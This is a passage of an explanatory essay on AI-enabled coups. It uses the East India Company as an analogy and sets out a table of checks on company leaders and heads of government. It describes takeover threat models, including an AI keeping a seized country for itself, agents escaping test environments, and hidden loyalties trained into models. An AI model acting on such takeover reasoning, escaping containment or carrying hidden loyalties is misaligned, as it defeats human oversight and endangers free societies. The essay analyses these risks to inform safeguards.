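Exclusive access also requires a large lead, and American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, a company with a three-month lead has models that can do tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rivals' models can. That advantage is probably too small to conquer a country. But if AI sped up research so much that the length doubled every month, the same lead would mean tasks eight times as long. The danger therefore depends a lot on whether AI development speeds up more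 at one company than at the others.

Finally, the AI would have to obey the plotter. If he replaced human accomplices with AI, he would also lose the people who could watch it for him. A system capable of seizing a country for him could keep the country for itself, and developers in 2026 couldn't contain their agents within test environments. That risk might deter a careful person, but it doesn't make anyone else safer, because a failed attempt could leave the AI in charge. A reckless leader might also wrongly believe his system was loyal.

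### A company with its own army

The English East India Company is an example of a private company that took on the powers of a state. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1757 its army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

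At home, the company depended on political influence. Many members of Parliament owned its shares, and some of its officials came back from India rich enough to buy seats there. Parliament got its best opportunity to impose controls when the company ran out of money in 1772 and asked for help. The Regulating Act of 1773 came with a loan of £1.4 million. It created a governor-general for Bengal and a supreme court in Calcutta, and made the directors show the government their letters from India on political and military affairs.

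Parliament could now see more of the company's business, but it still couldn't give the company orders. Charles James Fox's bill of 1783 would have handed control of the company to commissioners named by Parliament. The company campaigned against it, and King George III got the House of Lords to defeat it. William Pitt's India Act of 1784 was a compromise that let a government Board of Control rewrite the company's political instructions to India, while the directors kept the trade and most appointments. The arrangement resembled a government veto over a private company and lasted more than 70 years.

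The East India Company's rule in India ended after much of its Bengal army rebelled in 1857. The next year Parliament transferred the company's territories and forces to the Crown. Shareholders kept receiving a guaranteed 10.5 percent dividend, funded by Indian taxpayers, until 1874.

The comparison with AI companies fails in important ways. The East India Company never tried to rule Britain. It ruled people thousands of miles away who couldn't vote in British elections, and Parliament could threaten not to renew its charter. No AI company has an army, territory or the right to tax. But Parliament had 27 years between Plassey and the Board of Control to work out how to respond, whereas frontier AI changes within months. The East India Company's power also ultimately depended on human soldiers, who could rebel, while a company or government with an army of obedient machines wouldn't face that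 risk.

### Electricity, land and courts

Sceptics reply that a company can't overpower a state that controls the company's buildings, bank accounts and executives' freedom. A data center is enormous, can't be moved and needs huge amounts of electricity. A government can cut the power, send in the police or ask a judge to freeze the company's money. Anthropic's immediate shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 supports this view.

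This is a convincing reason to doubt that a company could defeat a functioning government by itself. It is weaker if the government depends on the company, because cutting the power would also stop the hospitals and agencies that use the company's models. It is weakest if the company's leaders are working with the president, since the police would then be on their side and the power would stay on. An alliance between a head of government and a developer seems more dangerous than a corporate rebellion, because it would combine legal authority and force with machines that don't refuse orders.

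### Checks that bind both sides

Weakening the companies by giving all their power to the state could therefore make things worse. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, discusses this problem using an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that people stay free only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong enough to restrain each other.

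Advanced AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. A government could use it to watch everyone and enforce every rule without relying on officials who might show mercy or object. Alternatively, companies and citizens could adopt AI much faster than public agencies. An office that received a million AI-written appeals a month couldn't answer them with its existing staff, and people might turn to private firms for services and protection that the state no longer provided. Bullock, Hammond and Krier want agencies to adopt AI so they can keep up, with technical safeguards and institutions that keep them accountable.

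The most useful checks on a takeover would restrain company leaders and heads of government alike. *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes several of them:

| Check | Effect on company leaders | Effect on heads of government |
|---|---|---|
| Models refuse to help anyone seize power | Founders can't use their own model in a plot | A president can't use a military version in one |
| Outsiders inspect training for hidden loyalties | They may find a loyalty that insiders added | They may find one that officials demanded |
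| The state buys models from several developers | No developer can shut down the government | A leader needs more than one company's help |
| Courts and legislators have strong models too | They can check what a company tells them | They can check what the executive tells them |

None of these checks is complete. Someone who steals a model's weights can retrain it to remove its refusals, and inspectors may miss a well-hidden loyalty. Using several suppliers also costs more than using one and gives spies more places to attack. Refusals should be the least controversial check, because a coup is illegal and even a contract for "all lawful uses" doesn't cover one. But a leader who plans a coup will say that his orders are lawful. A model used by the army would therefore need to treat some orders, such as arresting legislators to prevent a vote, as beyond any one official's authority.
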